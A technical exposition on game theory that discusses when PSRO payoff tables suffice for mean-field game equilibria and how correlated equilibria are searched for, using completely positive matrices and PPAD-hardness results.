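Other recent work changes how PSRO finds best responses. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) trains all players' best responses on one shared set of games. In Leduc poker, a small two-player game, its best variant comes close to standard PSRO's accuracy with half as many training games. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes the new policies as readable programs, in place of the usual neural networks trained with reinforcement learning.

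At first sight, mean-field games seem ideal for PSRO. All players are alike, so they can share one list Π_n = {π_1, …, π_n}, and there is only one best response to train per round. The obvious table has n² entries, however large the population is:

T_ij = J(π_i, μ^{π_j}).

Each entry in the payoff table is the return of a player who uses π_i while everybody else uses π_j. Adding a tenth policy requires only 19 new entries, but the table doesn't contain enough information to find an equilibrium.

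### Mixed players and mixed populations

In the restricted mean-field game, each player picks one of the n policies at the start and keeps to it. The population distribution ν is now a point in the smaller simplex Δ(Π_n), and ν_i is the share of players using π_i. The deviation gain

g_i(ν) = J(π_i, μ(ν)) − Σ_j ν_j J(π_j, μ(ν))

is what a player gains on average by switching to π_i. A restricted Nash equilibrium is a ν at which none of the n deviation gains is positive.

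In a two-player game, the table is all we need to compute such gains. If the opponent plays π_j with probability ν_j, the expected payoff of π_i is Σ_j ν_j T_ij, because the opponent always plays one of the listed policies and we can average over them. With N players, we average over combinations of the other players' policies in the same way. Muller and colleagues call this property linearity of evaluation.

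A mixed population in a mean-field game involves no such uncertainty. When a quarter of the players use A, the representative player always faces a population that is one quarter A. The sum Σ_j ν_j T_ij instead describes a situation in which everybody else uses A with probability 1/4 and nobody does with probability 3/4. The average return over these two extreme populations needn't equal the return in the mixed population.

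For example, suppose policy A pays x², where x is the share of the population playing A, and policy B always pays 1/4. The table is

| | Everybody plays A | Everybody plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | 1 | 0 |
| B earns | 1/4 | 1/4 |

According to the table, A earns x · 1 + (1 − x) · 0 = x against a mix with share x. The two policies earn the same when x = 1/4, so the table has a mixed equilibrium there. In the actual game, A earns x², so the two policies earn the same when x² = 1/4, or x = 1/2. At x = 1/4, A earns 1/16, and a player using A gains 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16 by switching to B. A quarter of the players use A, so the deviation gain g_B is 1/4 · 3/16 = 3/64.

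The game also has two pure equilibria. If everybody plays A, each player gets 1 and would get 1/4 by switching. If everybody plays B, each gets 1/4 and would get nothing by switching. The table is right about both because its columns describe exactly these populations. But when 40 per cent play A, it is wrong about which equilibrium players would move towards. It gives A a payoff of 0.4, above B's 1/4, so B-players would seem to gain by switching. A's actual payoff is 0.16, so A-players would gain by switching to B.

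No method of solving the table can recover the equilibrium, because a game with a different equilibrium has the same four entries. If A's payoff were x instead of x², the table would be identical, and the mixed equilibrium really would be at x = 1/4.

The error also makes PSRO's stopping rule unreliable. Suppose PSRO has both policies on its list and takes x = 1/4 from the table. The best response to this population is B, which is already on the list, so PSRO stops and returns a population that isn't an equilibrium. The proof that PSRO stops only at an equilibrium of the full game assumes that PSRO has solved the restricted game correctly.

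### The table belongs to a two-player game

With finitely many players, we can see the mixed equilibrium move from one value to the other. Let N players choose between A and B, let A pay the square of the share of the other players who choose A, and let B pay 1/4. If each player chooses A independently with probability x, the share of A among the others has mean x and variance x(1 − x)/(N − 1). The average of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so A earns

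x² + x(1 − x)/(N − 1)

on average. For N = 2 this is exactly x, as in the table, because the share among the "others" is either 0 or 1. The variance term shrinks as N grows, and setting the expression equal to 1/4 gives x = 0.25 for 2 players, about 0.37 for 3, 0.47 for 11 and 0.497 for 101.

The full payoff table for N players also contains the returns against mixed groups, such as 30 players using A and 70 using B. The n² table of the mean-field game contains only the returns against populations in which everyone uses the same policy. Solving it treats the whole population as a single opponent.

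Wang and Wellman, in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis for Mean Field Games* (2021), found the same problem independently of Muller and colleagues. They prove that an equilibrium of the table is generally not an equilibrium of the restricted game unless returns are linear in the flow μ. Both groups therefore use algorithms that estimate the returns at each new mixture as needed, which takes many more simulations than filling in a table.

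Non-linear returns are common. In the beach example, where people avoid crowds, the reward for a spot includes minus the logarithm of the density there. If everybody else is at one spot, the density at any other spot is zero and the reward for going there is infinite, so the payoff table could not be written down.

Returns can also be non-linear when the reward function is linear, if the transition probabilities depend on the population. Take the epidemic example again, with half the population infected at first and the same probabilities of infection and recovery. Suppose a share x of the players always socialise and the rest always keep their distance. The infected share is 0.35 + 0.2x after one period and

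0.245 + 0.266x + 0.072x²

after two. The x² arises because socialisers both spread the disease and catch it from one another. If half the players socialise, 39.6 per cent of the population is infected after two periods. Averaging the figures for x = 0 and x = 1 would give 41.4 per cent. Even a cost that is simply proportional to the infected share would therefore be wrong in a calculation based on unanimous populations.

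### Games for which the table is enough

The table doesn't have to give the right returns, only the right differences between them, because players compare policies within the same population. Muller and colleagues call a game diff-affine if, for every two policies π and π′, the difference

J(π, μ) − J(π′, μ)

is an affine function of the flow μ. If transitions don't depend on the population, a game is diff-affine whenever its rewards have the form

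r(x, a, μ) = C(μ) + r₁(x, a)·μ + r₂(x, a).

Here x is a state, C can be any function, and r₁(x, a)·μ is a weighted sum of the population shares, with weights that may depend on the player's own state and action. This form is sufficient because the probabilities of the player's possible state-action pairs add up to 1 at each time, so C(μ) adds the same amount to every policy's return and cancels when we subtract one policy's return from another's. The other two terms are affine in μ, and so are their averages along the player's path.

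The Suits, Hipster and Dominated-Action games, in which returns are shares of the population plus or minus constants, all have this form. The game in which A's return is x² does not, because the difference between its policies' returns is x² − 1/4. The x² term would not shift the equilibrium if it appeared in both returns. Suppose A's return is x + x² and B's is 1/4 + x². The table gives A a return of 2x and B a return of 1/4 + x, which are equal at x = 1/4, as the true returns are. The table therefore finds the right equilibrium, although it puts both returns there at 1/2 instead of 5/16.

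Muller and colleagues state that the reward form is also necessary if r is twice continuously differentiable, but this is too strong in general. If players have a type that no policy can change, such as their age group, C may also depend on that type, because the average of C is then the same under every policy.

We can now prove that the table is enough for Nash equilibria in a diff-affine game whose transitions don't depend on the population. Treat the table as a symmetric two-player game, in which a player who uses π_i against π_j earns T_ij. A distribution ν is a symmetric Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that both players use ν, if

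Σ_i Σ_j ν_i ν_j (T_kj − T_ij) ≤ 0 for every k.

Write D_ki(μ) for J(π_k, μ) − J(π_i, μ), so that T_kj − T_ij = D_ki(μ^{π_j}). An affine function of a weighted average is the weighted average of its values. Therefore,

Σ_j ν_j D_ki(μ^{π_j}) = D_ki( Σ_j ν_j μ^{π_j} ) = D_ki(μ(ν)).

The last step uses the fact that, without population-dependent transitions, the flow of a mixed population is the weighted average of the flows of its policies. Multiplying by ν_i and adding up over i gives

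Σ_i Σ_j ν_i ν_j (T_kj − T_ij) = J(π_k, μ(ν)) − Σ_i ν_i J(π_i, μ(ν)) = g_k(ν).

Since every step is an equality, ν is a symmetric equilibrium of the table if and only if g_k(ν) ≤ 0 for every k, which is the definition of a restricted Nash equilibrium. For the same reason, the table gives the correct deviation gains at every ν, not only at equilibria.

The table's equilibrium must be symmetric because there is only one population. In the Hipster game's table, one player choosing A and the other choosing B is also a Nash equilibrium, but no single population distribution corresponds to it.

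If a game is only nearly diff-affine, the table gives an approximate equilibrium. Suppose the rewards consist of a diff-affine part and a remainder that changes by at most δ as the population changes. Each return in the table is then off by at most δ per time step. The gain from deviating is the difference between two returns, so at an equilibrium of the table no player can gain more than 2δ per time step by deviating.

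### Existence without a table

A restricted Nash equilibrium always exists when rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in the population distribution, although the payoff table may not be enough to find one. The proof for the full game, which used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, doesn't require the set to contain every policy, so it also works with Δ(Π_n) in place of Δ(Π).

The proof uses the fact that returns are always linear in the player's own mix. It does not require them to be linear in the population's mix, as the table does. With two policies, A and B, we can prove that an equilibrium exists without Kakutani's theorem. Let d(x) be the return of A minus the return of B when a share x of the population plays A. If d(0) ≤ 0, everybody playing B is an equilibrium, and if d(1) ≥ 0, everybody playing A is one. Otherwise d is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so by continuity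 it is zero at some x in between. Both policies earn the same return at that x, so the mix is an equilibrium.

### Monotonicity carries over

Several algorithms for finding Nash equilibria depend on the game being monotonic. Muller and colleagues prove that a game is monotonic if and only if all its restricted games are, so shortening the list of policies cannot destroy this property.

They use a version of the condition that refers to returns, which also appears in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (2021):

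J(π, μ^π) + J(π′, μ^{π′}) − J(π, μ^{π′}) − J(π′, μ^π) ≤ 0 for all policies π and π′.

In other words, a player gains no more by switching from π′ to π when everybody plays π than when everybody plays π′. Lasry and Lions's inequality implies this condition if transitions don't depend on the population and the reward is the sum of a term that depends on the player's state and action and a term that depends on the state and the population.

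To prove this, we take any two population distributions ν and ν′ in a restricted game. Players can also play the full game by drawing a policy from ν or ν′ at the start and keeping to it. The inequality for the full game therefore applies to ν and ν′, so the restricted game is monotonic. The converse is immediate if we count the complete list Π as one of the possible lists.

Checking every pair of deterministic policies wouldn't be enough to show that a game is monotonic. Suppose people at a dance can lead, follow or sit out. Leaders earn the share of followers, followers earn the share of leaders, and those who sit out earn nothing. If the list contains only "lead" and "follow", each role becomes less attractive as more people choose it, so the game is monotonic. If it contains "sit out" and one of the roles, everybody earns zero, so the game is also monotonic. But with all three policies,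 dancing is more attractive when half the people lead and half follow than when everybody sits out, which violates the condition. A restricted game can therefore be monotonic when the full game is not, and an algorithm that works well on a short list may fail once the list grows.

The payoff table can give the wrong equilibrium even when the game is monotonic. Suppose A returns 1 − x² when a share x of players choose it, and B always returns 1/4. A becomes less attractive as more people choose it, so the game is monotonic and has a single Nash equilibrium, at x = √3/2 (about 0.87). The table again treats A's return as a straight line between its values at x = 0 and x = 1. That line is 1 − x, which puts the only equilibrium at x = 3/4. At x = 3/4, however, A returns 7/16 and B returns 1/4, so a player using B gains 3/16 by switching to A.

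## Why is a distribution over distributions harder to search than a simplex?

When a payoff table is not enough, an algorithm must search for an equilibrium of the restricted game by estimating returns at one population distribution after another. A Nash equilibrium is a single point of the simplex Δ(Π_n), while a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the points of that simplex.

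### Three minimisation problems

We can write all three searches in terms of g_i(ν), the deviation gain from switching to policy π_i.

| Equilibrium | Minimise | Over |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | max_i g_i(ν) | points ν in Δ(Π_n) |
| Coarse correlated | max_i E_ρ[g_i(ν)] | devices ρ in P(Δ(Π_n)) |
| Correlated | max_{i≠k} E_ρ[ν_i (g_k(ν) − g_i(ν))] | devices ρ in P(Δ(Π_n)) |

The expectation in the last row is the pairwise gain G(π_i, π_k), because g_k(ν) − g_i(ν) is the difference between the returns of π_k and π_i. With n = 10 policies, the coarse problem has 10 expectations and the correlated problem has n(n − 1) = 90.

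In each case, a value of zero or less means the search has found an equilibrium. The Nash value is never below zero, because the average of the gains g_i(ν), weighted by the shares ν_i, is always zero. The correlated and coarse values can be negative. In the Suits game, following a public coin toss between "everyone wears A" and "everyone wears B" earns 1, while opting out earns 1/2, so the coarse value is −1/2.

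With n policies, the Nash problem has n − 1 unknowns, since the last share follows from the others, while the correlated and coarse correlated problems have infinitely many. For example, with two policies, a population distribution is a single number between 0 and 1, but a correlation device is any probability distribution on that interval, and no finite list of numbers can describe all of those. Because of this difference in dimension, Muller and colleagues call computing the weaker equilibria "potentially more involved" than computing a Nash equilibrium. The word "potentially" is justified because every restricted Nash equilibrium also solves the other two problems, so anyone who can find one doesn't need to search the larger space.

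The objective that Muller and colleagues display for correlated equilibria in their 2021 paper is not the one in the table. They minimise

E_{ν∼ρ, π∼ν}[ max_i J(π_i, μ(ν)) − J(π, μ(ν)) ],

with the maximum inside the expectation. The deviator then chooses the best policy separately for each ν, which is possible only for someone who sees the draw. Averaging over π turns the expression into E_ρ[max_i g_i(ν)], the average of the Nash objective over the draws. This is zero only if the device draws nothing but Nash equilibria, so minimising it would miss every other correlated equilibrium. The formula seems to be a slip. Both the definition of an MFCE in the same paper and its later linear programme have the deviator choose one replacement for each recommendation, as in the table.

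### Two unstable populations that make an equilibrium

The difference matters in the game where policy A yields x², with x the share of players using A, and policy B always yields 1/4. Its Nash equilibria are x = 0, x = 1/2 and x = 1. Suppose a device draws x = 0.6 with probability p and x = 0.2 otherwise. At 0.6, A yields 0.36, which is 0.11 more than B. At 0.2, A yields 0.04, which is 0.21 less than B. Neither population is a Nash equilibrium, since players using B would gain by switching at 0.6 and players using A would gain by switching at 0.2.

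The pairwise gains are

G(A, B) = p · 0.6 · (−0.11) + (1 − p) · 0.2 · 0.21 = 0.042 − 0.108p,

G(B, A) = p · 0.4 · 0.11 − (1 − p) · 0.8 · 0.21 = 0.212p − 0.168.

The first is at most zero if p is at least about 0.39, and the second if p is at most about 0.79. For any p in between, the device is an MFCE and therefore also an MFCCE. At p = 1/2, obeying earns 0.262 on average, compared with 0.25 for always playing B and 0.2 for always playing A. The objective with the maximum inside would be 0.043 for this device, so the device would not be identified as an equilibrium.

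In this game, any two shares on opposite sides of 1/2 form an equilibrium for some range of probabilities. We can always choose p so that A and B are equally good for a player who has heard no recommendation. Hearing "A" is then evidence that the device drew the larger share, where A has the higher payoff, and hearing "B" is evidence that it drew the smaller share, where B does. The player therefore does better by following the recommendation in both cases.

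### How many atoms are enough?

Although the space of devices is infinite-dimensional, a device with finitely many atoms can always give the same expected gains. Suppose a coarse correlated equilibrium has more than n + 1 atoms. To keep all n expected gains fixed, any new probabilities for these atoms must satisfy n + 1 linear equations, one for each gain and one that makes the probabilities sum to 1. There are more unknowns than equations, so we can move the probabilities along a straight line until one of them reaches zero, then drop that atom. Repeating this leaves a device with at most n + 1 atoms and the same expected gains.

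This is the argument behind Carathéodory's theorem, which states that any weighted average of points in d-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. When returns are continuous, the theorem also applies to devices with infinitely many atoms. A coarse correlated equilibrium therefore needs at most n + 1 atoms and a correlated equilibrium at most n(n − 1) + 1. One more atom is enough to preserve the average return as well.

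For ten policies, the numbers of unknowns are:

- Nash: 9 shares.
- Coarse correlated: 11 atoms with 9 free shares each, plus 10 free probabilities, which makes 109.
- Correlated: 91 atoms with 9 free shares each, plus 90 free probabilities, which makes 909.

These are upper bounds. If returns are continuous, a refinement of Carathéodory's theorem removes one atom in each case, because the simplex is connected, and the totals fall to 99 and 899. If the aim is just to find some equilibrium, one atom is enough, provided it is a Nash equilibrium.

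The bounds depend on the number of possible recommendations being finite. In polynomial games, a few players choose from a continuum of actions and their rewards are polynomials. *Correlated Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2008) notes that some correlated equilibria of these games have arbitrarily many atoms, or even infinitely many, and are not mixtures of other correlated equilibria. Any action in the continuum can be recommended, and each has its own conditions for obedience. In a restricted mean-field game, only the population distribution varies continuously, and a player can receive only n different recommendations.

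### Searching for weights, or for atoms as well

If we fix a list of atoms ν_1, …, ν_K and look only for their probabilities ρ_1, …, ρ_K, the coarse problem becomes a linear programme:

minimise t subject to Σ_k ρ_k g_i(ν_k) ≤ t for every i, with ρ_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k ρ_k = 1.

The gains g_i(ν_k) are fixed numbers that we can estimate in advance. The correlated problem has the same form, with n(n − 1) inequalities. The solution is the best device with these atoms, but it may not be an equilibrium. In the x² game, no probabilities on x = 0.2 and x = 0.4 give an equilibrium, because B has the higher payoff in both populations.

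When the atoms are also unknown, each term ρ_k g_i(ν_k) is a product of one unknown and a function of others, and the problem is no longer convex. In the x² game, for example, the device that draws 0.6 or 0.2 with equal probability is an equilibrium, and we can list its atoms as (0.6, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.6). A convex set of solutions would also contain the average of these two lists, (0.4, 0.4). This average is not an equilibrium, because it always draws x = 0.4, where a player using A gains 0.09 by switching to B.

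The Nash problem is usually not convex either, so a search that only moves downhill can get stuck. Suppose A always pays more than B, and the difference is 0.01 + (x − 1/2)². The only Nash equilibrium is for everybody to play A. The largest deviation gain at x is

(1 − x) (0.01 + (x − 1/2)²).

This is 0.035 at x = 0.3 and falls to about 0.005 near x = 0.51. It then rises to about 0.020 near x = 0.82 before falling to zero at x = 1. A downhill search that starts at 0.3 stops near 0.51 and never reaches the equilibrium.

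A search over devices can avoid this trap. Each expectation E_ρ[g_i(ν)] is linear in ρ, so their maximum is convex in ρ. Starting from the device that always draws x = 0.51, we can gradually shift probability to x = 1. The gain from opting out to play A then falls steadily from 0.005 to zero, because the device never draws any of the populations in between.

But we can only shift probability to x = 1 if that point is already an atom. A search that keeps a few atoms and moves them has to cross the same hill as a Nash search. The problem is convex only if every point of the simplex is available as an atom from the start, and then it has infinitely many unknowns.

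### A grid over the simplex

An obvious compromise is to make the list of atoms a fine grid and leave the rest to the linear programme. If all shares are multiples of 1/20, the number of grid points is the number of ways to divide 20 equal parts among n policies:

| Policies | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 3 | 231 |
| 5 | 10,626 |
| 10 | about 10 million |
| 20 | about 69 billion |

With three policies, the correlated problem has 231 unknown probabilities and six inequalities, which a computer can solve almost instantly. With ten, it has about 10 million unknowns, and we first have to estimate the returns of all ten policies at each grid point. The coarse programme always has an optimal solution with at most n atoms, so with ten policies at least 10,014,995 of the 10,015,005 probabilities can be zero. Almost all of this work is therefore unnecessary, but we don't know in advance which grid points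 we can skip.

The grid also becomes less accurate as the list of policies grows. With three policies, the nearest grid point assigns the wrong policy to at most 1 in 30 players. With ten, it can be wrong for 1 in 8. Matching the three-policy accuracy with ten policies would take steps of 1/75 and about 370 billion points. Muller and colleagues consider using a grid to find equilibria with high average returns, but reject it because it would take too much computation.

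A grid may not contain an exact equilibrium. In the Hipster game, where players avoid the crowd, the only coarse correlated equilibrium always draws the even split. If the shares are multiples of 1/M and M is odd, the even split isn't on the grid. The best device on the grid alternates between the two nearest points, and a player who opts out gains 1/(2M²). This gain is 0.02 for M = 5 and about 0.001 for M = 21.

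### Searching over moments

If returns are polynomials in the population shares, we can describe a device without listing its atoms. In the x² game, multiplying out the pairwise gains gives

G(A, B) = E[x]/4 − E[x³],

G(B, A) = E[x²] − E[x³] + E[x]/4 − 1/4.

Whether a device is an equilibrium depends only on its first three moments, which are the averages of x, x² and x³ over its draws. The device that draws 0.6 or 0.2 with equal probability has moments 0.4, 0.2 and 0.112, which give gains of −0.012 and −0.062.

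The conditions are linear in the moments. With ten policies and returns that are quadratic in the shares, there are 219 moments up to the third degree, far fewer than the 909 unknowns above. Finding an equilibrium would be a small linear programme if some device could produce any list of 219 numbers as its moments. The hard part is to decide which lists are possible, since moments constrain one another. For example, E[x²] can't be smaller than the square of E[x].

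*Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* (Zhu and Savla, 2020) applies this approach to road traffic. Delays depend on how many drivers take each road and on a random event, such as an accident. To minimise total travel time, a planner who knows about the event recommends routes to some of the drivers, who follow a recommendation only if they expect no other route to be faster. The other drivers choose for themselves, knowing the planner's method but not the event.

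If delays are polynomials in the traffic on each road, and the routes of the drivers without recommendations are fixed, both the planner's objective and the drivers' conditions are linear in the moments. Zhu and Savla conclude that at least one optimal device has finitely many atoms, and they give an upper bound on the number. They can then search for the atoms and their probabilities jointly by minimising a polynomial subject to polynomial constraints.

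This joint problem is still not convex, so Zhu and Savla run a local search from many starting points and compare the result with a lower bound on the travel time. The bound comes from a sequence of semidefinite programmes, which are like linear programmes but require certain matrices of unknowns to be positive semidefinite. Standard algorithms solve a semidefinite programme efficiently, but the programmes grow quickly along the sequence. In the simulations, the gap between the local search and the bound became negligible. For two parallel roads whose delays are affine in the traffic, the first programme in the sequence gives the exact answer.

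### When only pairs of players matter

In diff-affine games whose transitions don't depend on the population, second moments are enough. Let M = E[νν^T] be the matrix of pair probabilities for two random players. The payoff table T gives the difference between the returns of π_k and π_i at ν as Σ_j ν_j (T_kj − T_ij). Multiplying by ν_i and averaging over the draws gives

G(π_i, π_k) = Σ_j M_ij (T_kj − T_ij).

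The expected gain from opting out in favour of π_k is the sum of these over i. Both sets of conditions are therefore linear in M. With ten policies, the symmetric matrix M has 55 different entries, and 54 of them are free because all the entries of M add up to 1.

The same inequalities define the symmetric correlated equilibria of the two-player game with payoff table T. The only difference is in which matrices are allowed. A device for two players can use any symmetric matrix of non-negative entries that add up to 1, so the two-player problem is an ordinary linear programme. In a mean-field game, M must have the form

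M = Σ_k ρ_k ν_k ν_k^T.

A matrix is completely positive if it equals BB^T for some matrix B with no negative entries. M is completely positive because we can use the vectors √ρ_k ν_k as the columns of B. Conversely, every completely positive matrix whose entries add up to 1 comes from a device. If b_k is a column of B and s_k is the sum of its entries, the device draws b_k/s_k with probability s_k². A Nash equilibrium corresponds to the special case M = νν^T, where B has the single column ν.

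The game in which Stein and colleagues found that private information beats every symmetric Nash equilibrium also shows how much the extra requirement can reduce the players' returns. In population terms, the returns of π_1, π_2 and π_3 are ν_2 + ν_3, 2ν_1 + ν_2 and ν_1 + ν_3. With only two players, a device can randomly choose one to play π_1 and have the other play π_2. They earn 1 and 2 respectively, an average of 1.5, and neither gains by disobeying. No mean-field device can achieve this, because when a population uses only two policies, two randomly chosen players have the same policy at least half the time.

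The mean-field device that earns more than Nash always gives π_1 to an eighth of the population. With probability 5/7, the rest all get π_2, and otherwise they all get π_3. This is a mean-field correlated equilibrium (MFCE) with an average return of 17/16, whereas no symmetric Nash equilibrium earns more than 1.

The set of allowed matrices also has a more complicated shape. Stein and colleagues give another game with three policies in which part of the boundary of the set of equilibria is curved. A finite list of linear inequalities can't describe this set exactly, because it only produces sets with flat faces.

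### Testing whether a device exists

With up to four policies, it is enough to check that a symmetric matrix has non-negative entries and is positive semidefinite, so a semidefinite programme can find the equilibria. These two conditions are no longer sufficient when there are five or more policies.

For example, we can arrange five policies in a ring and require that two random players receive the same policy 46 per cent of the time, different policies that are not neighbours 54 per cent of the time, and neighbouring policies never, with each policy treated alike. The matrix of joint probabilities has 0.092 on the diagonal, 0 for neighbours and 0.054 elsewhere. Its entries are non-negative, and it is positive semidefinite because its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.005.

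But no device can produce it. Of any three policies on the ring, at least two are neighbours, so a draw that never pairs neighbours uses at most two policies. Two random players then receive the same policy at least 50 per cent of the time, so 46 per cent is impossible. The semidefinite test accepts any figure above about 44.7 per cent, while the true minimum is 50 per cent.

Larger versions of this puzzle explain why there is probably no fast test for complete positivity. Suppose the ring is replaced by any network of policies, with links between some of them. The lowest probability with which a device can give two random players the same policy or linked ones is then 1/α, where α is the size of the largest group of policies with no links between them. In the ring, α is 2. Finding α is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which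 nobody knows one.

Dickinson and Gijben (2011) used this connection in *On the Computational Complexity of Membership Problems for the Completely Positive Cone* to prove that testing complete positivity is NP-hard. Many researchers believed this had already been proved, but nobody had worked out the details. The proof uses an older method for optimising over a convex set with only a test of whether a point belongs to the set. With a fast test for complete positivity, this method would find α quickly. Dickinson and Gijben also show that the problem remains NP-hard even if either answer is accepted for matrices very close to the boundary.

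Finding a suitable B would prove that a matrix is completely positive, but *An Analytic Center Cutting Plane Method to Determine Complete Positivity* (2020) reports that one method for finding B works poorly near the boundary of the set of completely positive matrices. Optimising over the whole set is harder still. For diff-affine games, Muller and colleagues suggest fixing the number of atoms and using a quadratic solver to search for the atoms and their probabilities together. This avoids testing for complete positivity, but the problem is again not convex.

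The usual alternative is to require only that the matrix be positive semidefinite with non-negative entries. *Hardness of some optimization problems over correlation polyhedra* (2026) notes that we can check these conditions in polynomial time, up to a chosen precision, by computing the eigenvalues and inspecting the entries. *On Completely Positive and Semidefinite Programs for Moment Bounds* (2026) calls the resulting semidefinite programme a tractable relaxation of the original problem. But with five or more policies, the relaxation's solution may be a matrix like the one for the ring, which satisfies every equilibrium condition but does not specify what to recommend.

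These hardness results concern testing a given matrix and optimising an arbitrary criterion. Finding a single equilibrium can be easier, because we can choose which one. *A partial proof of Nash's Theorem via exchangeable equilibria* (Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2010) notes that, for symmetric two-player games, one can compute a correlated equilibrium with a completely positive matrix in polynomial time.

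## Does the larger search space make correlated equilibria harder to find than Nash equilibria?

When the list of policies is short, correlated equilibria are not harder to find than Nash equilibria. We can find an approximate correlated equilibrium in time that grows polynomially with the length of the list, while nobody knows such a method for Nash equilibria and most researchers doubt that one exists. A correlation device has infinitely many unknowns, but the conditions on it are linear and few. Correlated equilibria become hard to find in some games with too many policies to list, and in games where one player's allowed actions depend on what the others do.

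### Problems that always have a solution

Proving NP-hardness, a common way to show that a problem is hard, doesn't suit the search for a Nash equilibrium. NP-hardness typically comes from not knowing whether a solution exists, but we know that a continuous game has an equilibrium, so the only difficulty is finding it.

The complexity class PPAD covers searches of this kind. Its defining problem, End-of-the-Line, is set in a network of perhaps 2^100 points joined by one-way arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a short program computes the neighbours of any point. We know one point where a path starts and have to find another point where a path starts or stops. There must be one, because the path from our starting point can't go on forever or loop back on itself. But following it could take 2^100 steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every such network.

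PPAD consists of the search problems that translate into End-of-the-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line translates into it in polynomial time, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of them. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* that lower bounds based on cryptographic assumptions support the belief that no such algorithm exists.

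Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard if players may gain a small amount by deviating, as long as that amount shrinks like a power of 1/n, where n is the number of actions.

### Nash equilibria with linear rewards

This hardness carries over to the simplest mean-field games. Suppose there is one state and n actions, and the reward for action i is linear in the population shares:

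r(i, μ) = (Aμ)_i = Σ_j A_ij μ_j.

A policy is an action, so μ = ν. A population distribution ν is a Nash equilibrium if (Aν)_k ≤ ν^T A ν for every k. As in other diff-affine games, these equilibria are the symmetric Nash equilibria of the payoff table, which here is A. Any difficulty therefore comes from solving the table, not from missing information.

To show that the problem is PPAD-hard, we turn an arbitrary two-player game into a game of this form. Let R and C contain the rewards of the row player and the column player. We can assume that all entries are positive, since adding a constant to every reward changes no equilibrium. Now give the population all the row player's actions and all the column player's actions, with the rewards

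A = [ 0  R ; C^T  0 ].

Bernasconi and colleagues use the same block matrix. Players who choose a row action earn something only from those who choose a column action, and vice versa. Suppose that in equilibrium a share p of the population chooses row actions, distributed as x, and the rest choose column actions, distributed as y. If p were 1, everybody would earn 0 and could earn more with a column action, so p is less than 1. By the same reasoning, p is greater than 0. A player who chooses row action i earns (1 − p)(Ry)_i, and players use only the best actions, so x is a best response to y. Likewise, y is a best response to x, so (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

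For example, suppose the row player earns 3 if both players choose the same side of a coin and 1 otherwise, while the column player earns 1 if they choose the same side and 2 otherwise. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players randomise evenly and earn 2 and 1.5 on average. In the mean-field version, 4/7 of the population plays as the row player and 3/7 as the column player. Row players then earn 3/7 × 2 and column players earn 4/7 × 1.5, which both equal 6/7.

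The translation also works for approximate equilibria. If all entries of R and C are between 1 and 2, then p is between about 1/4 and 3/4. An ε-MFNE with ε up to 0.05 then gives a pair (x, y) from which neither player can gain more than 6ε by deviating. Finding an ε-MFNE is therefore PPAD-hard when ε shrinks like a power of 1/n. Below, we find correlated equilibria to the same accuracy in polynomial time.

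### Games with a time dimension

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove that mean-field games that unfold over time are also hard, even with only two periods, transitions that don't depend on the population and rewards that are linear in it. In their construction, half the players start in a state that represents the row player and half in one that represents the column player. In the first period, each player chooses a strategy by moving to a state that represents it. In the second, each player receives that strategy's average payoff against the other half of the population.

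If the original players have K_1 and K_2 strategies, K_1·K_2 policies cover every relevant choice, with one policy for each combination of moves from the two starting states. The problem is therefore hard even if the list of policies is short.

Yardim and colleagues also consider rewards calculated from the population shares using arithmetic, maxima and minima. With these rewards and two periods, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the tolerance is some fixed constant divided by the number of states.

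In stationary games, the horizon is infinite and the population distribution must stay constant over time. If transitions depend on the population, then even before we look for an equilibrium, it is PPAD-complete to find a distribution that one given policy leaves approximately unchanged. Games with a finite horizon don't have this problem, because we can compute the flow μ(ν) forward from the initial distribution.

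All these results concern the worst case. Yardim and colleagues note that finite-horizon games are tractable if they are monotonic and their transitions don't depend on the population, but the block matrix usually produces non-monotonic games.

### An adversary who picks the deviation

For correlated equilibria, we can use the idea behind Hart and Schmeidler's existence proof for finite games. We derived the mean-field version below ourselves.

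We start with the coarse case. Imagine an adversary who tries to show that opting out of a device ρ is worthwhile. The adversary chooses a weight λ_i ≥ 0 for each listed policy π_i, with weights that add up to one, and scores

Σ_i λ_i E_ρ[g_i(ν)].

This is a player's average gain from opting out and drawing a policy at random from λ. The device is an ε-MFCCE if this gain is at most ε for every λ.

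Suppose first that the adversary has to reveal λ before we choose the device. We can then reply with the device that always draws ν = λ. The score is

Σ_i λ_i J(π_i, μ(λ)) − Σ_j λ_j J(π_j, μ(λ)) = 0.

A player who opts out does exactly what the rest of the population does and so earns the same. This reply works whatever the rewards are, and we can find it without knowing them.

In an equilibrium the order is reversed, because the same device has to withstand every λ. By the minimax theorem, the order makes no difference when the score is linear in both sides' choices, as it is here. We can prove this directly. Each population distribution ν gives a point g(ν) = (g_1(ν), …, g_n(ν)) in n-dimensional space. The expected gains that devices with finitely many atoms can produce are the weighted averages of these points, which form a convex set C.

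Suppose every point of C had at least one coordinate of t or more, for some t > 0. Then C would not meet the set of points whose coordinates are all below t. Both sets are convex, so a hyperplane separates them, and there are weights λ with Σ_i λ_i c_i ≥ t for every point c in C. The weights can't be negative, because the coordinates in the other set can be arbitrarily low. But C contains g(λ), for which the sum is zero, which is a contradiction. So for every ε > 0 there is a device from which no player gains more than ε by opting out.

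The proof assumes only that returns are finite. If they are also continuous in ν, then C is closed and bounded, and some device has no positive gains. This gives an exact MFCCE without Kakutani's theorem.

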